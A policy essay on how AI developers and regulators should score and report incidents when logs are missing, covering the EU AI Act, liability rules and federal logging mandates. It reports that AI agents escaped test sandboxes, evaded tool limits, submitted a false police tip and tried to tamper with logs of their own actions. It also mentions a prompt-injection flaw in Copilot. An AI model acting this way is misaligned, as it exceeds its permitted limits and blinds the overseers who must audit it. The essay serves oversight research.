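In August, Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no examples of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the walled-off environment for a test, to reach forbidden outside systems. That finding covers only tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. Anthropic did find that models had taken advantage of sandboxes it had set up wrongly, though without compromising anything outside.

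### What the October review left out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the less severe cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

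Most of the cases came from the review that began in July, in which Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier four and then for milder ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. The four categories could therefore cover a few events or thousands. Without those numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a rate, compare it with another company's or tell whether it improves next year.

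The review is also unfinished. Anthropic is now searching a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its own staff's use of Claude, and the training environments in which Claude has internet access. The number of known cases will probably rise, partly because of surveillance bias, as it did at the hospitals that scanned more patients for clots.

### The false police tip

One of the October cases drew a public rebuke. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form as though it might have information about a case.

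The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

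The criticism is understandable, since a false tip could waste detectives' time or give a family false hope. But part of the delay was the time it took Anthropic to find the tip. If a company had run the same test and deleted the transcripts, it would never have reported the tip, and the police would have had only a piece of spam from an unknown person. Nobody could have accused that company of reporting late.

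### Did the companies that published fare worse?

In the short run, OpenAI and Anthropic probably attracted more criticism than they would have by publishing nothing. They received hostile headlines and letters from Congress, and they were the two companies that the European Commission later asked for more information about their incidents. Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its new monitoring works, a restriction that a company unaware of the problem would not have imposed.

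However, much of the criticism was about how little the companies had disclosed. Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and failed to fully answer most of his questions, and he asked it to commit to a technical report as deep as OpenAI's. Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for bringing in independent investigators but found the limits on the investigation alarming. Disclosing something may therefore expose a company to more demands than disclosing nothing, which gives critics little to ask about.

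A fair comparison would need a company that had similar incidents and did not disclose them, but nobody can identify one without knowing what it has withheld. Some companies that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, and others may not have looked for them. OpenAI is also a poor example of voluntary disclosure, because Hugging Face had discovered the break-in itself and might eventually have traced it. Anthropic is a better example, at least for the October cases, because the police did not know that an AI model had written the tip.

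OpenAI's decision to publish had one clear benefit for others. Anthropic started searching two days after the announcement, and Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the April incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Incidents among ordinary customers

All of these cases arose in the companies' own tests, where they control the environment and can store everything. Ordinary use is harder to watch. In Yan and colleagues' (2025) study of generative AI cloud services, mentioned in the first section, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Without those reports, the provider would have learned of these incidents later or not at all. Monitors detected the other 61.7% of known incidents, but their share of all incidents was lower if some escaped both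 people and monitors.

Customers usually notice when a service stops working, but they are less likely to notice when it sends one of their letters to a stranger. The figure from cloud services may therefore overstate how well human reports would catch many AI harms.

Some customers also ask the provider not to keep records. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises that once it has handled a request, it will not store the request or the model's reply. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this, because an attacker can't steal data the provider hasn't kept.

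Suppose Alder sells its assistant to a hospital on these terms. On Monday a fault starts to garble drug doses in some replies, and on Thursday an engineer discovers it. Alder's billing records show that the hospital sent 9,000 requests in between. The engineer reproduces the fault in the laboratory, where it affects about one reply in 200, so Alder can estimate that around 45 replies were wrong. It cannot tell which ones, or which patients they concerned. Hospital staff can check the replies if the hospital saved them in its own files, but otherwise no one can.

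Alder could still check each reply as it passes through and store only a warning flag, but that check would catch only what engineers already know to look for. The 2026 searches worked because companies could search old transcripts for things they hadn't known to look for earlier.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another search of this kind. Anthropic had a model read every message people sent while the filters were off, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

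Readers can assess that conclusion, including its weak points, because Anthropic described what it had checked. The model may have failed to flag some dangerous chats, and a random sample of 30 is small. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had concealed real misuse, the sample would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. If Anthropic had stored no transcripts, it could still have announced that it had no evidence of misuse, but it would have had almost nothing to check.

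Under an evidence discount, Alder's incident at the hospital would score lower than the same incident at a customer whose data Alder keeps, even if Alder and the hospital agreed to zero retention only to protect patients' privacy.

### Has any AI company cut its logs to lower severity?

None of these reports, letters and news stories shows an AI company cutting its logs to make an incident look less severe. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring after their incidents, even though this is likely to give them more incidents to explain. Both were under intense public scrutiny at the time, so their behaviour reveals little about how companies without that scrutiny would act.

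As with the studies of hospitals, cars and cyberattacks, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that organizations never keep fewer records because of reporting rules. Proof would probably have to come from inside an organization, for example from an email that linked a shorter retention period to a reporting rule.

The available record concerns access to evidence that already exists. Anthropic did not give Casar the logs he asked for. He also first asked in August whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them, and he had received no answer when he wrote again on 2 September. OpenAI says the outside experts who helped it respond, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were working for its lawyers. That arrangement can keep their findings privileged, though OpenAI still published a long technical report.

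## Treating missing evidence as the worst plausible case

Anthropic could correct its first, milder judgement of its incidents because it still had the transcripts. When nobody has such records, an assessor must still choose a severity, and an evidence discount resolves the doubt in the company's favour. A worst-case default resolves it the other way. It treats whatever the company cannot show as the worst outcome still plausible, until evidence narrows the possibilities. The rule has three steps:

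1. The assessor records severity as a range. The bottom is the harm that the evidence proves. The top is the worst harm that the system could have done and that the evidence does not rule out.
2. Whoever has to act on the incident uses the top of the range.
3. New evidence can move either end, and the assessor notes what moved it.

In the earlier example, Alder's and Birch's AI assistants sent customers' documents to strangers one weekend. Alder's incident rates 8, based on its full logs. Birch can prove only one misdirected document, which rates 5, but it cannot rule out an outcome that would rate 9.

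| | Severity range | Score with the evidence discount | Score with the worst-case default | Report due at 7 under the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, full logs | 8 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Birch, thin logs | 5 to 9 | 3.5 to 5.6 | 9 | Yes |

Suppose instead that the fault had misdirected only three replies, none of them sensitive. Alder would have scored 3 based on its logs and would not have had to report. Birch would still have scored 9. Good records can therefore lower a company's score under this rule. CVSS 4.0 rewards evidence in a similar way.

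### How bad is plausible?

If assessors assumed the worst without limit, every unlogged fault would count as a catastrophe and the scores would be useless for setting priorities. Aviation authorities face this problem with near misses, where the actual harm is zero. Under the European Union's *common European risk classification scheme*, an assessor first picks the type of accident the event would most likely have become, such as a mid-air collision. The assessor then uses the aircraft's size and its proximity to populated areas to estimate how many people could have died. A small plane over farmland therefore gets a lower severity score than an airliner over a city. The assessor scores the probability of the accident separately.

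For an AI system, the equivalent limits are its permissions, the data it could read, the number of users and how long it ran with the fault. Birch might establish them as follows:

| Limit | What Birch can show | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The assistant could read and attach documents, but not delete them or make payments | Lost files and stolen money |
| Data | The document store held letters and invoices, but no passwords or card numbers | Card fraud |
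| Users | 2,500 customers had documents in the store | More than 2,500 victims |
| Running time | The faulty version ran for 63 hours and sent 6,000 replies | Leaks before the weekend |

On these facts, the worst plausible outcome is that strangers received documents belonging to all 2,500 customers, including medical letters, and Birch's assessor rates that outcome 9.

Birch needs evidence for each limit on the worst case. If it cannot show when the fault began, the estimate should assume that the fault has been present since the last version Birch can show worked properly. If Birch claims that the fault could affect only customers who uploaded a file that weekend, it should have to demonstrate this from the code, because a company with poor records benefits from a low limit. Birch's settings file and daily tally are easy to keep and raise few privacy concerns, because they contain no customer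 conversations.

Permissions are a weak limit for AI agents that can hack. OpenAI designed its test environment so that agents would get software through an internal service instead of contacting the internet directly, but the agents exploited flaws in that service and got out. An assessor who relied on the design would have ruled out harm to any outside company. Assessors should therefore count a limit only if separate evidence shows it held, such as records from a firewall that the agents could not alter. Without that evidence, the worst plausible case for a capable agent may be very severe, because its operator doesn't know what it reached.

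### When full logs become the cheaper choice

In the earlier model of incentives, the evidence discount lowered Birch's score from 10 to 4, which made thin logs €1.5 million a year cheaper. Keep the model's other numbers (a 20% chance of an incident, €1 million per point and €0.3 million for full logs), but give Birch the top of its range, 14 (the model's scale doesn't stop at 10):

- Full logs: 0.2 × 10 × €1 million + €0.3 million = €2.3 million
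- Thin logs: 0.2 × 14 × €1 million = €2.8 million

Full logs are now €0.5 million cheaper, even if Birch gets no other benefit from them. The top of the range must exceed the true severity by enough to pay for the logs:

required excess = extra cost of logs ÷ (probability × price per point)

Here that is 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 1), or 1.5 points, so any score above 11.5 is enough. The result is fragile, though, as a few changes show:

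| Case | Full logs | Thin logs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin logs score 14 | €2.3m | €2.8m | Full |
| The scale stops at 10 | €2.3m | €2.0m | Thin |
| An incident is 1% likely, not 20% | €0.4m | €0.14m | Thin |
| Nobody notices half of the incidents at a company with thin logs | €2.3m | €1.4m | Thin |

The last row shows the rule's most serious problem. An assessor can assume the worst only about an incident that somebody has noticed. With these numbers, people must notice at least 82% of the incidents at Birch (2.3 ÷ 2.8) for full logs to be the better choice. The worst-case default therefore works best for faults that customers or outsiders will notice anyway, where only the extent of the harm is in doubt.

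### Urgent response

Assuming the worst plausible case is easiest to justify in the first minutes of an incident, when waiting may let the harm grow and staff can often reverse a cautious decision later. *Severity Levels*, a guide from the alerting-software company PagerDuty, recommends this under the heading "Always Assume The Worst". It says staff who cannot decide between two levels should use the higher one and review the choice afterwards, because arguing about severity during an incident wastes time.

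OpenAI announced a similar rule in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI expects the teams paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, this rule could have stopped the runs roughly five hours sooner. It is harder to judge whether it would have changed the response to the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. The agents had scanned the network, so on a strict reading the alert was not a false positive and the run should have stopped, two weeks before the breach. But staff could have called it a false positive because scanning is normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI's report does not define the term. The June alert also came from a network security tool, while OpenAI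 describes the 30-minute rule for the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so the rule may not have covered it.

Pausing an internal test does little harm, but switching off an assistant that nurses use to check drug doses could hurt patients. Assuming the worst about the fault is therefore not enough to decide which choice is more cautious. The hospital needs a range for the harm from stopping as well as for the harm from continuing.

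### Reports to a regulator

Article 87(7) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which covers medical devices, already requires a manufacturer to report a potentially reportable incident within the normal deadline even if it is unsure whether it has to. Article 87(6) allows an incomplete first report if the manufacturer needs one to meet the deadline. The European Union has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 19 July 2026.

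The doubt can concern either the harm or its cause. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance from a group of national representatives, covers both. If a manufacturer cannot rule out that an incident could have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health, it must treat the incident as serious. This includes near misses, such as when a nurse stepped in and nobody was hurt. A causal link counts as reasonably possible if the manufacturer cannot reasonably rule out the device as a contributing cause. The guidance is not legally binding. A January 2025 revision made only minor clarifications, according to QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*.

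Suppose Birch sells software that reads scans, and a doctor complains that it missed a tumour and that the patient's health has seriously worsened. Birch stored neither the scan nor the software's output, so it cannot rule out its software as a cause. The medical-device rule therefore requires a report, whereas an evidence discount would make one less likely. Birch must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days if the patient died or the decline was unanticipated.

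Article 73 of the EU AI Act has similar deadlines but no equivalent paragraph on cases of doubt. Adding one would settle whether a provider that cannot connect a harm to its system must still report within 15 days.

Like HIPAA's presumption that a breach has occurred, the medical-device rule applies only once somebody knows of a possible incident.

### Penalties and public rankings

Filing a report takes a company some time, and the company can correct it later. A fine based on the top of the range would punish Birch for harm that may never have happened. The authority should therefore set the fine by its best estimate of the harm, even if it used the top of the range to demand the report.

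That is fairer, but it weakens the incentive to keep logs. Suppose that €0.4 million of the €1 million per point comes from reporting and investigation, which use the top of the range, and €0.6 million comes from fines and bad publicity. Full logs still cost €2.3 million in expectation. The cost of thin logs depends on how the authority and the public score the incident:

| Severity used for fines and publicity | Expected cost of thin logs |
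|---|---|
| 14, the top of the range | €2.8m |
| 10, the average for similar incidents | €2.32m |
| 4, the harm that Birch can prove | €1.6m |

With the average, the two choices cost almost the same. If the authority fines Birch only for proven harm, thin logs are clearly cheaper again, even though the reporting rule treats missing evidence as the worst plausible case. A separate fine for failing to keep required records might restore the incentive to keep them without punishing unproven harm (see the next section).

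Public rankings have a similar problem. A newspaper that ranked companies by the top of each range would count missing information as harm, while ranking them by the bottom would make companies with poor records look safest. *Scheming in the wild*, which builds an index of deceptive AI behaviour from social media posts, tells raters to choose the lower of two scores when unsure and to give a post zero if it includes no transcript. This is sensible for that index, because people can invent stories and its high scores have to be reliable. But comparing companies this way would favour any company whose product made it hard for users to save or share a conversation.

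Publishing the range avoids choosing one end of it. Mengesha and colleagues give each database entry a lowest and highest estimate of the number of harms, and they treat the recorded total as a minimum. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates confidence separately. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), it also notes missing information and distinguishes direct and indirect severity from severity that the rater inferred. A ranking could show inferred harm in a lighter colour, though an inferred rating is not necessarily the worst plausible one.

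Researchers can also decline to rank a company when its range is too wide, as Mengesha and colleagues do for trends they cannot estimate. An engineer responding to an alert doesn't have that option, because doing nothing leaves the system running.

### Would regulators drown in reports?

A rule that counts every unknown as the worst case could produce an enormous number of alarms. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured this for a filter that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The filter establishes sixteen facts about each exchange, such as how distressed the person seems, and applies fixed safety rules to them. If it cannot determine a fact, it assumes the more dangerous answer. They tested it on 500 borderline prompts:

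| Treatment of unknown facts | Reply passed unchanged | Filter added a referral to a professional | Filter blocked the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | 56 | 364 | 80 |
| Ignore them | 471 | 5 | 24 |

Sending every exchange with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The prompts came from a benchmark designed to catch excessive caution, so false alarms were likely. In a different sample of 294 conversations, ignoring the unknowns changed only two outcomes. The burden of a worst-case default therefore depends heavily on how often facts are unknown.

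Some of the unknowns may have arisen because the language model that extracted the facts was not told whether the absence of any sign of distress meant "none" or "cannot tell". An incident form with the same ambiguity could cause many harmless events to be rated as worst cases. Lyu and colleagues also have no evidence that the default catches crises that the alternatives would miss, but the two clinicians on the project chose to keep it after seeing its drawbacks.

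Too many reports can also make each one less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) examines this for banks, which must report transfers they suspect are money laundering. Banks can be fined for laundering they fail to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose a bank handles 100 laundering transfers and 900 legal ones, and its checks classify 90% of each correctly. The checks flag 90 laundering transfers and 90 legal ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, half of its 180 reports concern laundering. If it reports all 1,000 transfers, only a tenth do, and the reports don't help the authorities decide which transfers to investigate.

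The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Suppose a report costs $100, checking a transfer costs $50 and the authorities discover 10% of unreported laundering. Takáts (2006), an earlier version of the article, gives formulas that imply three outcomes for these invented numbers:

| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Below about $7,600 | It does not check transfers, because paying the occasional fine is cheaper |
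| Between about $7,600 and $82,000 | It checks transfers and reports the ones it flags |
| Above $82,000 | It reports everything |

The upper limit comes from the unflagged transfers. Ten of the 820 involve laundering, so the expected fine for not reporting one is (10 ÷ 820) × 10% × the fine. This equals the $100 cost of a report when the fine is $82,000.

US figures are consistent with the theory. Suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines grew. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, but many other things affect prosecutions, so this is weak evidence that the extra reports did any damage. In Italy, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*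 that banks filed more reports after on-site inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report therefore does not always lead to useless reports, at least when it comes from inspectors.

Takáts's result also depends on the assumption that a bank either reports a transfer or doesn't, and can't tell the authorities how suspicious the transfer is. An incident form can let companies report their uncertainty. Birch can report a range of 5 to 9 and explain that it does not know who received the documents, while Alder reports an 8 and attaches a count. An official can then sort the reports without treating them as equally certain.

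Staged reports would reduce the work further. Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report ask only for what a company can reasonably provide, such as the system involved, the main types of harm, a rough estimate of the amount of harm and the suspected causes. More technical detail can follow if the regulator needs it. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 first reports and spends 15 minutes on each, then 20 hours on each of the 50 that look most worrying. That takes 1,250 hours, whereas investigating all 1,000 in full would take 20,000.

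This saving disappears if officials must study every report in depth. MedTech Europe (2025), which represents device manufacturers, complains that some bodies that certify medical devices believe they must review every incident report a manufacturer submits, which it argues the law does not require. MedTech Europe has an interest in lighter review, but a rule that encourages reporting when in doubt does need to let officials choose which reports to pursue.

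Part of the objection still holds. A nervous company could easily enter "0 to 10" for every incident, and the regulator would again receive uninformative reports. Requiring evidence for the ceiling, as in Birch's table of limits, would make such ranges harder to submit. Takáts's own remedies include lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well and a fee for each report. A fee would be a poor choice for AI incidents, since it would discourage the uncertain reports that the worst-case default is meant to obtain.

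### Small firms and worried customers

A company with five employees may keep few logs because it cannot afford better ones. A worst-case default could then give it a higher severity score than a richer competitor with the same fault. The ceiling gives small companies some protection, because a company with 60 customers cannot have leaked documents from 2,500 customers.

Companies can also narrow a range without keeping everyone's conversations. In the earlier example of the hospital and the garbled drug doses, the upper limit is 9,000 wrong replies until an engineer reproduces the fault, measures the error rate, and estimates about 45. If that rate is right, the true number would usually fall between about 32 and 58, so Alder no longer has to assume that every reply was wrong.

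The cost of logging is still unfair to small firms. An extra €0.3 million a year might be trivial for Alder but ruinous for a start-up that handles equally sensitive letters. A regulator could cap the investigation costs or fines that a small firm has to pay. It should not lower the severity rating, because a leaked medical letter does the same damage whatever the company's size.

Unnecessary warnings may also harm customers. If Birch writes to all 2,500 people whose documents might have leaked, but only 412 replies were misdirected, at least 2,088 of the letters (about five in six) will go to people whose documents stayed private. Some recipients will worry for no reason, and others may ignore the next warning.

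A regulator can receive the worst-case report first and decide later whether customers need to be told. The GDPR similarly sets a higher threshold for telling individuals than for telling the authority. If customers can protect themselves, such as by changing a password, Birch should probably write to them early and admit that it doesn't know whose documents leaked. If they can do nothing, a short delay while engineers narrow the range may be kinder. But if the range never narrows, Birch must either alarm roughly 2,000 people unnecessarily or leave up to 412 uninformed. Staged reports and confidence fields cannot solve that problem, because nobody recorded whose documents leaked.

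## Requiring records and penalising their absence

Lawmakers can try to prevent gaps in the evidence by requiring every company that runs a certain kind of AI system to keep the same minimum set of logs. Having no logs is then a breach, whether or not anyone can prove that the system did harm.

An inspector can ask to see a company's logs at any time, even if nobody has noticed an incident. In the earlier model, thin logs saved Birch €1.5 million a year. To cancel that saving, the fine for missing logs must be at least:

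fine = yearly saving from thin logs ÷ yearly chance of an inspection

To deter companies from not keeping records, the fine has to be €15 million if inspectors visit one company in ten each year, but only €3 million if they visit half. The EU AI Act allows fines for breaches of its logging duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A medium-sized company could therefore still gain by not keeping records unless inspections were frequent or regulators regularly imposed the maximum.

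The fine is also useless if the law requires the wrong logs. If the law required only the start and end time of each conversation, Birch could comply and still be unable to count its misdirected letters.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act deal with logs, and all three cover only high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*; activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*).

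| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically if they help to identify risks or substantial modifications, or to monitor the system in use | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep these logs, so far as it controls them | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
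| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep these logs, so far as it controls them | The same |

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the duty to report serious incidents as starting 16 months before the duty to keep logs.

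Some systems will be exempt for longer because, under Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. The 2026 amendment had to clarify the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Birch could launch recruitment software without proper logging in November 2027 and sell it for years if it avoided significant design changes.

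Article 12 lists specific items to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The log must therefore include the image when the system mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, but it need not include the image when the system fails to recognise a real suspect, which makes that second error harder to find later.

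For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Suppose Alder's recruitment software logs each applicant's score and the version of the model that produced it, while Birch's software logs only crashes and updates. Birch's logs probably don't meet the requirement, because they would not help anyone spot discrimination. But an inspector would have to show that the unlogged events are relevant, which is slower than pointing to a missing item on a list.

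Six months may also be too short. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have missed an incident like Anthropic's from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. The Act does require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and applicants who suspect discrimination may well take more than six months to complain.

These articles would not have covered Anthropic's tests anyway. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring or border control, and a hacking test inside a laboratory is not a high-risk use. A developer that screens its own job applicants with its own software would have to keep logs, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use. Article 1, reproduced by ETO AGORA, lists the rules for general-purpose models separately from those for high-risk systems, and the voluntary Code of Practice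 for general-purpose models leaves such logging optional.

### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log events in AI systems generally, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that standard to the Act. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that a provider that follows the European standard will be presumed to comply with the law.

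Neither standard was final in June 2026. The international standard had just reached the final-draft stage, after national bodies voted on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November and February. It is unclear whether ISO and IEC have since published the standard. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May, more than 15 months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave providers six months to apply the standard. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list late standards among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

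To save time, the European standards bodies adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Any comments will then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition may therefore omit an important kind of event even if a reviewer has pointed out the gap.

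The German engineering association VDE summarised the international draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). Routine operation, automated checks and human interventions can all trigger a log entry. The entries cover error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, times and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Much of this describes failures that the software detects. When Birch's assistant attached a stranger's letter to a reply, nothing crashed, and the software would have recorded a successful delivery. To make the fault possible to find, a provider would have to log successful deliveries too, including who owned each document and who received it.

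The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sets requirements for how providers decide which events to log and makes them keep reassessing that choice. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since systems that score borrowers and systems that control lifts need different records. But this flexibility weakens the assumption that all providers keep the same logs. Regulators could restore some uniformity with a short list of compulsory records for each common use, such as every applicant's score, the model version and the final decision for recruitment software.

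Even those items would miss some failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems share work, which ordinary logs of inputs and outputs do not capture. A log may show that a recruiter clicked "reject" but not whether she read the application or just accepted the AI's score.

### What an investigator needs from an agent's records

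AI agents take many steps and use outside tools, so explaining their failures requires more kinds of record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups these into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Suppose an agent buys 400 train tickets for a user who wanted four. Each possible cause leaves its trace in a different place:

| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it |
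|---|---|
| The user typed the wrong number | The user's prompt |
| A web page contained hidden instructions | The text of the pages the agent read |
| The software around the model garbled its order | That software's own inputs and outputs |
| An update changed how the model behaves | The model version and a log of changes |
| The booking site returned an error and the agent kept retrying | The site's responses to the agent |

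A receipt for 400 tickets would prove the harm but would not help explain it. The agent's written reasoning can help, but it does not always accurately describe what produced the action. Investigators may therefore need to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version and settings. If the company has deleted the old model, a rerun could be impossible even with perfect logs.

In that study, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan distinguish what a company should report from what it should keep. Reports can contain redacted logs, while the company stores complete inputs and outputs in case investigators ask for them. They illustrate the difference with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Public notices described the flaw, but outsiders would have needed the prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's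 defences to tell why Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

Sidhu and colleagues add that logs should make alterations detectable, a sensible precaution now that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own actions. They also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five made only vague commitments. The companies may do more monitoring than their policies describe, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

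### When missing evidence counts against its holder

Courts can also penalise missing records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the manufacturer doesn't, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

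Suppose an AI heating controller sets fire to a customer's kitchen. If Alder has logs and withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If Birch's controller never recorded anything, Birch can truthfully tell the court that it has no logs at its disposal. A recital extends disclosure to documents the company must create by compiling or sorting the evidence it has, but Birch has no logs to compile or sort.

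A second route in the directive may also apply to Birch. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that cannot log its operation although the law requires it to. Compulsory logging and liability work best together here, because the duty to log makes an empty record evidence for the victim. Birch could still argue that logs document fires but do not protect anyone against them. The route is also of little use until a logging duty applies, which under the AI Act will be December 2027 at the earliest.

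Victims can use a third route if they face excessive difficulty in proving their case, especially because of technical complexity. They must still show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the damage, which may be hard without logs.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data files. It does not cover a breach of privacy by itself, so the customers whose letters Birch sent to strangers would need to sue under another law, such as the GDPR.

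In the United States, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have preserved records for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot replace them. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

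The committee that drafted the rule had a good reason for this limit, because records lost through carelessness might have helped the company that lost them. Assuming that they would have hurt the company could lead to a wrong decision. But the limit also means that a company can often keep few records without facing that assumption, as a comparison with the directive shows.

| What happened to the logs | EU Product Liability Directive | US Rule 37(e) |
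|---|---|---|
| The company has them and withholds them | The court presumes a defect | Does not apply, but other rules punish this |
| The company deleted them to defeat a lawsuit | Unclear, since they are no longer at its disposal | The judge may presume they were unfavourable |
| They expired before anyone foresaw a lawsuit | Probably no presumption | No penalty |
| They never existed and no law required them | Probably no presumption | No penalty |
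| They never existed although safety law required them | Possible presumption of a defect | No penalty under this rule |

The committee's notes explain the last entry in the US column. Breaking some other duty to keep records does not by itself show that a party failed to take reasonable steps for a particular lawsuit.

An older American case, *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), came closer to dealing with logs that were never made. Film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films and had left its server logging switched off. The judge ordered the operators to start saving the information, reasoning that they could do so because it existed briefly in the server's memory. She declined to punish them for what they had not saved before. A court can therefore make Birch start recording during a lawsuit, but this would not produce records of the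 weekend when the fault occurred.

### When the US government ordered its agencies to log

After the SolarWinds attack, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies in August 2021 to improve their logs. Its memorandum, M-21-31, required agencies to keep most types of log searchable for 12 months and then in cheaper storage for another 18. It defined basic, intermediate and advanced levels of logging, and gave agencies two years to reach the advanced level.

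The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 agencies when the two years were up. Three had reached the advanced level, three had reached the basic level, and 17 had not reached even the basic level. Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a shortage of staff, among other things.

Agencies have no profits to protect, so this suggests that even organisations with little reason to hide incidents can fail to keep good logs. The order carried no fines, and an AI company facing fines might move faster. Still, the audit shows a clear strength of compulsory records, since auditors could identify the 17 agencies without waiting for a break-in at any of them.

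In 2023, the US State Department detected a break-in to its email using a log it could see only because it paid for a premium licence. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that open mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They began reading mail in mid-May. On 15 June, the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mailboxes through a rule they had written to check the log, which recorded every mail item someone opened. They alerted Microsoft the next day.

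The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the attack, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people. Customers on cheaper licences did not have the log that revealed the attack. Microsoft later made more logs available at no extra charge and doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. A duty to keep records that applied only to a service's users would not solve this problem, because the seller decides which events they can record. The log was useful to the State Department largely because someone had written a rule to check it.

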